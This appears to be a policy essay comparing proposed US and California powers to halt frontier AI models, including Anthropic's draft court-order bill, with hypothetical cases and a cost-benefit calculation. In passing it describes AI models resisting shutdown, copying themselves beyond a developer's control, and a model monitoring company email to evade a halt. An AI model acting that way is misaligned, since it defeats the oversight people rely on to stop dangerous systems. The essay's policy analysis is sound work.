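Shutdown orders can apply to models that companies use internally, because H.R. 9917 doesn't limit shutdowns to models on sale and California's plan includes stopping training. California also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A company could do that work entirely in-house, where customers wouldn't notice a problem.

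Neither plan can do much about published weights. H.R. 9917 doesn't cover a developer that only publishes weights and hosts no service, though the Secretary must consider how developers release weights when he updates the definitions. The California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. It proposes that developers agree on shutdown plans with their cloud providers and that independent experts regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Those tests could prevent some escapes, but they can't retrieve models that people have already downloaded.

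A shutdown can also harm people who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of continuity for businesses that rely on a model. If the hospital's appointment system stops at three in the morning, patients may miss treatment. H.R. 9917 requires the developer to notify users as soon as practicable, which may be after the system has failed. CISA could do more for the hospital by requiring Larkspur to keep an earlier, safer version of Heron ready to take over. Officials would also be less reluctant to order a shutdown, because preventing a possible cyberattack would no longer mean certain disruption.

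### Vague triggers

The Atlantic Council objected to the June shutdown because the government had applied "criteria the public has never seen". Both plans would improve on that by writing a test into public law, but parts of the test would still be vague. Officials and developers could easily disagree about what goal a model was pursuing, or when a risk of losing control becomes serious.

Supporters can reply that no legislature can list every dangerous thing a future model might do. A precise threshold, such as ten deaths, is often met only after the harm has happened. As a reasonable compromise, H.R. 9917 could keep its broad definition for incident reports, where a false alarm does little damage, and allow emergency orders only if a loss of control has harmed outsiders or probably soon will.

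### Political misuse

An official with a shutdown power could use it, or threaten to use it, against a company that had criticised the administration. H.R. 9917 contains few protections against this. The Secretary must consult two officials, but both serve the same president. The Secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. CalMatters says California's governor, Newsom, is widely expected to run for president, and a future governor in that position might gain from a dramatic order against an unpopular company.

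Lieu responds that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June restriction supports his argument, since the government took two models offline without either of his proposed safeguards, a report to Congress or an express right to go to court. But H.R. 9917 doesn't make its procedure the only one available, so a Secretary of Commerce who wanted to avoid the D.C. Circuit could still send an export-control letter. The bill would need an exclusivity clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act to prevent much misuse.

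### One state and a national service

If California ordered Larkspur to shut Heron down, a hospital in Texas would also lose the model, even though its patients have no vote in California. If other states had the same power, the most cautious state could decide for the whole country.

The Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to a California law on how farmers treat pigs, although the law affected farms mainly in other states. The ruling helps California, but the law applied only to pork sold in the state, and a national shutdown would also affect customers elsewhere. California would have a stronger case against a developer that runs its model from San Francisco than against one with offices in Texas and computers in Ohio. The state probably could not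 stop a federal agency from using Heron either, because states generally may not control federal operations.

California could limit an order to users within the state, but this would protect Californians poorly because someone in Nevada could still use Heron to attack a water system in Sacramento. Newsom responds to the whole objection that Washington has failed to act, and that a state facing an imminent attack can hardly be expected to wait for Congress. A compromise would let California stop a model nationally for a few days, but only if the developer operates from the state, and a court would have to approve any extension. Texas and other affected states should be able to oppose an extension in that court.

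## Anthropic's draft bill: a judge issues the order

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government could stop a model only after persuading a judge that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan would each let an official stop a model first and face a court afterwards.

Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing the draft to lawmakers. The News International points out that the bill would regulate Anthropic itself. Few companies know as much about what happens when the government halts a model, so Anthropic's authorship doesn't discredit the bill, but every clause that protects developers also protects Anthropic.

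### From a test result to a court order

Suppose the draft covers Larkspur, and an outside evaluator finds that Heron could break into real water utilities. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe what would follow:

1. The evaluator reports the danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Larkspur may pay the evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
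2. Commerce decides whether to act. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend the model.
3. Commerce asks a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt Heron.
4. The judge decides whether Heron poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
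5. If she finds such a risk, she can suspend Heron's development, deployment or internal use.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case rather than simply forward the evaluator's report, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. She would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to Larkspur, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell her to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge could hardly overlook that harm, since it is the reason for the petition, but Larkspur's lawyers would argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

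The list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. It apparently omits chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the omission of AI-powered fraud and notes that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

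thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything either, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. That is only partly right, because the test for an order is what a model might foreseeably do. Commerce could have used the attack as evidence that the same agents might soon do something worse. Anthropic also says the draft requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which describes the July attack well.

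Commerce might still be able to issue an order without a judge. Commerce itself issued the June order that took Fable and Mythos offline, probably under export controls. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft would not replace those controls. If he is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by sending another export letter, and the bill would not prevent the kind of order Anthropic has most reason to fear.

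### Anthropic's position in June, October and November

On 10 June 2026, two days before Commerce halted its models, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and to give the government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Larkspur would be covered because of its revenue.

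In an essay accompanying the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison fits the October draft badly, because the FAA can ground an airline without a court order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists four risks that Amodei wanted mandatory tests to cover: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Automated AI research is not among the dangers that would justify a court order under the draft, although Hashim credits the bill with handling it elsewhere.

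The framework and the draft differ most on state law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, quotes the framework as opposing preemption unless Congress passes a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He argues in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fails this condition because it is weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws. The draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Hashim, it would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

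That last clause could have immediate effects. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Calvin says the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model, and he seems to be right about state courts.

Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite the preemption clause. Cimino said Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) describe a new outline that Amodei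 published on 30 November, which went further.

| | June framework | October draft | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | It poses catastrophic risks | It poses a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold, from one of three dangers | It poses an unacceptable risk to society, or its abilities outrun its safeguards |
| Who tests it | Independent evaluators | Evaluators that register with Commerce but need no licence | Government agencies or licensed outside bodies |
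| State laws | Stay, unless the federal law is very strong | Give way on several subjects | Can be stricter than the federal minimum |

The November outline says that the government should have the power to block a model, which could mean an order from an official or a judge. Its second ground for blocking would make a judge's work easier. If the law specified which abilities require which safeguards, she could compare Heron's test results with a published list instead of predicting when somebody might attack a water system.

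Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His party takes control of Congress in January, so a bill that seemed ambitious in June may by then look like the industry's starting position in negotiations.

### How a court can act within hours

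A court can act quickly to stop something dangerous by issuing a temporary restraining order, a short injunction that keeps things as they are until the judge can fully hear both sides. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these orders. Unless the final bill displaced the rule, Commerce could probably ask for one against Heron on the day it filed its petition.

Judges have moved very fast when the government claimed an emergency. On 15 June 1971, government lawyers asked a federal judge in New York to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He granted a restraining order the same day. Four days later, after a hearing, he refused to extend the ban, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on 30 June. The case also shows the harm a mistaken order can do, since further orders on appeal kept the newspaper from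 publishing the papers for most of those 15 days.

Commerce would normally have to notify Larkspur before the judge ruled, but a telephone call can be enough. Rule 65 allows an order without notice on two conditions. First, a sworn statement or verified complaint must give specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. Second, the government's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice, or why notice should not be required.

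For Heron, the sworn statement might come from the tester. He would have to describe how Heron broke in, how closely the simulation matched real utilities, and why an attack could happen within hours rather than months. Simply stating that Heron is dangerous would not be enough. The judge would usually consider the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction, with the burden on Commerce. At this stage, though, she can rely on written evidence that nobody has cross-examined.

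Commerce would struggle to justify giving no notice. Courts usually allow orders without notice when a warning would let the defendant hide money or destroy evidence, and a large company with a known address can join a call in 20 minutes. There might be an exception if Heron had access to Larkspur's email and had already resisted a shutdown, since a warning to the company could also reach the model.

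If releasing a model counts as speech, the rule is even stricter. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside a ten-day order against a white supremacist group's rallies because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group.

An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good reason, and for longer only if Larkspur agrees. She must schedule the preliminary injunction hearing as early as possible, and Larkspur can ask her to lift the order after giving two days' notice, or less if she allows it. Heron would lose $42 million in sales over 14 days and $84 million over 28.

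Larkspur would probably never recover that money. A private company that wants a restraining order normally has to post security, which the court can use to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, but Rule 65 exempts the federal government. Congress could provide for paying AI developers for wrongful halts, which might also make judges more willing to order halts.

Cimino compares the draft's procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, lets the Labor Secretary ask a district court to stop work where a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement can remove it. An order issued without notice lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to go to court, workers can sue to make him do so. The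 reported draft has no comparable provision for a water utility that thinks Commerce is ignoring a warning about Heron.

Congress chose a different design for mines, where a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger underground must order the miners out without asking a judge or anyone else for approval. The difference is hard to explain on principle, but it suggests that either design is possible in American law.

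### What it costs to wait

A simple calculation shows when it is worth halting a model while a court decides. Let C be the cost of the halt per day, H the harm that a catastrophe would do, and p the chance that the catastrophe happens on any given day if the model stays in use. A day's halt costs C and prevents expected harm of p × H. The halt is therefore worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

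If a company with Anthropic's May 2026 revenue lost all of it, the loss would be about $129 million a day. For the expected damage from a catastrophe to exceed that loss, the daily chance of the catastrophe would have to be above about 13% if it would cost $1 billion, or 1.3% if it would cost $10 billion.

A daily chance of 13% is extreme, because it makes disaster more likely than not within a week. At the draft's minimum of $1 billion, this calculation would therefore rarely justify halting the largest developer's models. It would justify halting a smaller company's models far more often, since Heron, for example, earns $3 million a day, which lowers the same two thresholds to 0.3% and 0.03%.

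The estimate of p has to include the chance that the evidence is wrong. Suppose a model that can in fact attack utilities would have a 2% chance each day of causing a $10 billion disaster, but there is only a 50% chance that the tester is right. Then p is 1%, which is slightly too low to halt Anthropic's models and more than enough to halt Heron. The answer can change once a second laboratory repeats the test, which is a reason to keep the first halt short and then decide again.

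The calculation also shows why the court's speed matters. If p is 2% and H is $10 billion, leaving the model in use for six hours while a judge reads the papers carries an expected harm of about $50 million. Leaving it in use for 30 days carries about $4.5 billion. A court-issued order is therefore a reasonable design if the judge rules within hours, but a very poor one if the ruling takes a month. The 72 hours the draft allows for the evaluator's report could easily add more delay than the judge does, and Congress could cut that to a few hours under either design.

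Several important things are missing from the sum:

- **Lives.** The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate 50 deaths come to $650 million, but an engineered disease that killed 100,000 people would come to $1.3 trillion. A daily chance of one in 10,000 would then justify halting even Anthropic's models. No figure really captures a disaster from which a society could not recover.
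- **Users' losses.** A hospital that loses its appointment system may suffer far more than the price of its subscription. If users together lost as much again as the developer, every threshold would double. On the other side, revenue overstates the developer's own loss, because a halt saves computing costs and postpones some sales instead of destroying them.
- **Mistaken or political orders.** The formula assumes an honest estimate of p. An official who wants to punish a company can simply claim that p is high, and the threat of a halt may win concessions from developers without any order.
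- **The judge's limits.** Waiting for a ruling is worthwhile only if the ruling is better than the official's first guess, and few judges have ever assessed a frontier model.

### Why a judge should act first

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially on emergency shutdowns. He also supplied part of the best argument for Anthropic's design. He said that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the shutdown power if they distrusted the executive branch, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it.

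A court in California has already ruled that the government retaliated against Anthropic, and review after the fact came too late to prevent much of the disruption. If a judge has to sign the order, officials must at least give their reasons in writing and under oath to someone the president cannot dismiss, which might deter an official with a weak case from filing at all.

A court-issued order is also easier to defend under the Constitution. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) advises lawmakers to plan for challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment before they restrict the release of models. *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case, required the censor to go to court and prove its case. Commerce would do that under the draft, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer has to sue. Due process is also simpler under the draft, because the developer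 normally gets a hearing before it loses anything.

### Why the model should stop first

thezvi's answer is that model blocking has to mean "take it down first". Workplace and chemical accidents do ordinary amounts of damage, he argues, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. A company can survive a wrongful halt of a few days. If a model has copied itself to other computers by the time the judge rules, her order may achieve nothing.

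Uncertainty is the harder problem for a court. When a judge can't tell who is right, the side with the burden of proof loses, and under the draft that is always Commerce. Suppose the evidence suggests a 2% daily chance of a $10 billion disaster. The calculation favours a halt, but a judge who wanted proof that the disaster would probably happen would refuse to order one. The draft requires only that the *risk* be foreseeable and imminent, so she should ask whether there is probably a 2% chance. Under pressure, in an unfamiliar field, she could easily confuse the two questions. Calvin adds that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, which would be hard to do in an afternoon.

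The government may also have little evidence to bring to the judge. thezvi notes that the evaluator is likely to be the government's only source inside the company, and the company chooses the evaluator. Because the draft has no licensing, Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

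The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks Anthropic is terrified that the executive branch could stop it at a moment's notice, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Piper may be right that this fear motivated the bill, but the fear is reasonable and other developers should share it. The better criticism is that the draft protects against abuse twice, by requiring a judge to issue the order and by setting a test that Commerce could rarely meet in time.

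thezvi comes close to conceding this. He describes the workplace procedure, with its restraining order without notice, as stopping the danger first "with a fig leaf". If Congress used a similarly light test for the first few days, the two sides would be much closer than their language suggests. Commerce would need only credible sworn evidence of an imminent danger to get a restraining order. The judge would apply the draft's full test, without deference, at the later hearing.

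### An order that lapses unless a judge confirms it

Congress could also let an official act at once but require the government to seek a court's approval afterward. Foreign intelligence law already works this way. The Attorney General can begin emergency surveillance without a court order but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance has to end if the court refuses.

An AI version could be faster. Commerce would halt Heron at noon on Monday and file its evidence by noon on Tuesday. The halt would lapse at noon on Wednesday unless a judge had confirmed it, and Commerce could not issue another on the same facts. An unjustified order would cost Larkspur at most $6 million in sales before it ended. A company of Anthropic's size would lose about $258 million, less than a third of the smallest economic catastrophe that the draft covers.

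This arrangement would address thezvi's concern about speed and keep the burden of proof on the government. But the judge would need technical help. The intelligence court can call on outside technical advisers, and the Washington court could keep a similar list of AI specialists with security clearances and no ties to the developers.

Two days is still long enough for an official to do harm on purpose. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, and a 48-hour halt that week could have cost it far more than two days' revenue. Congress could discourage such abuse, though not rule it out, by requiring the Secretary to sign each order personally and publish the reasons once it ended.
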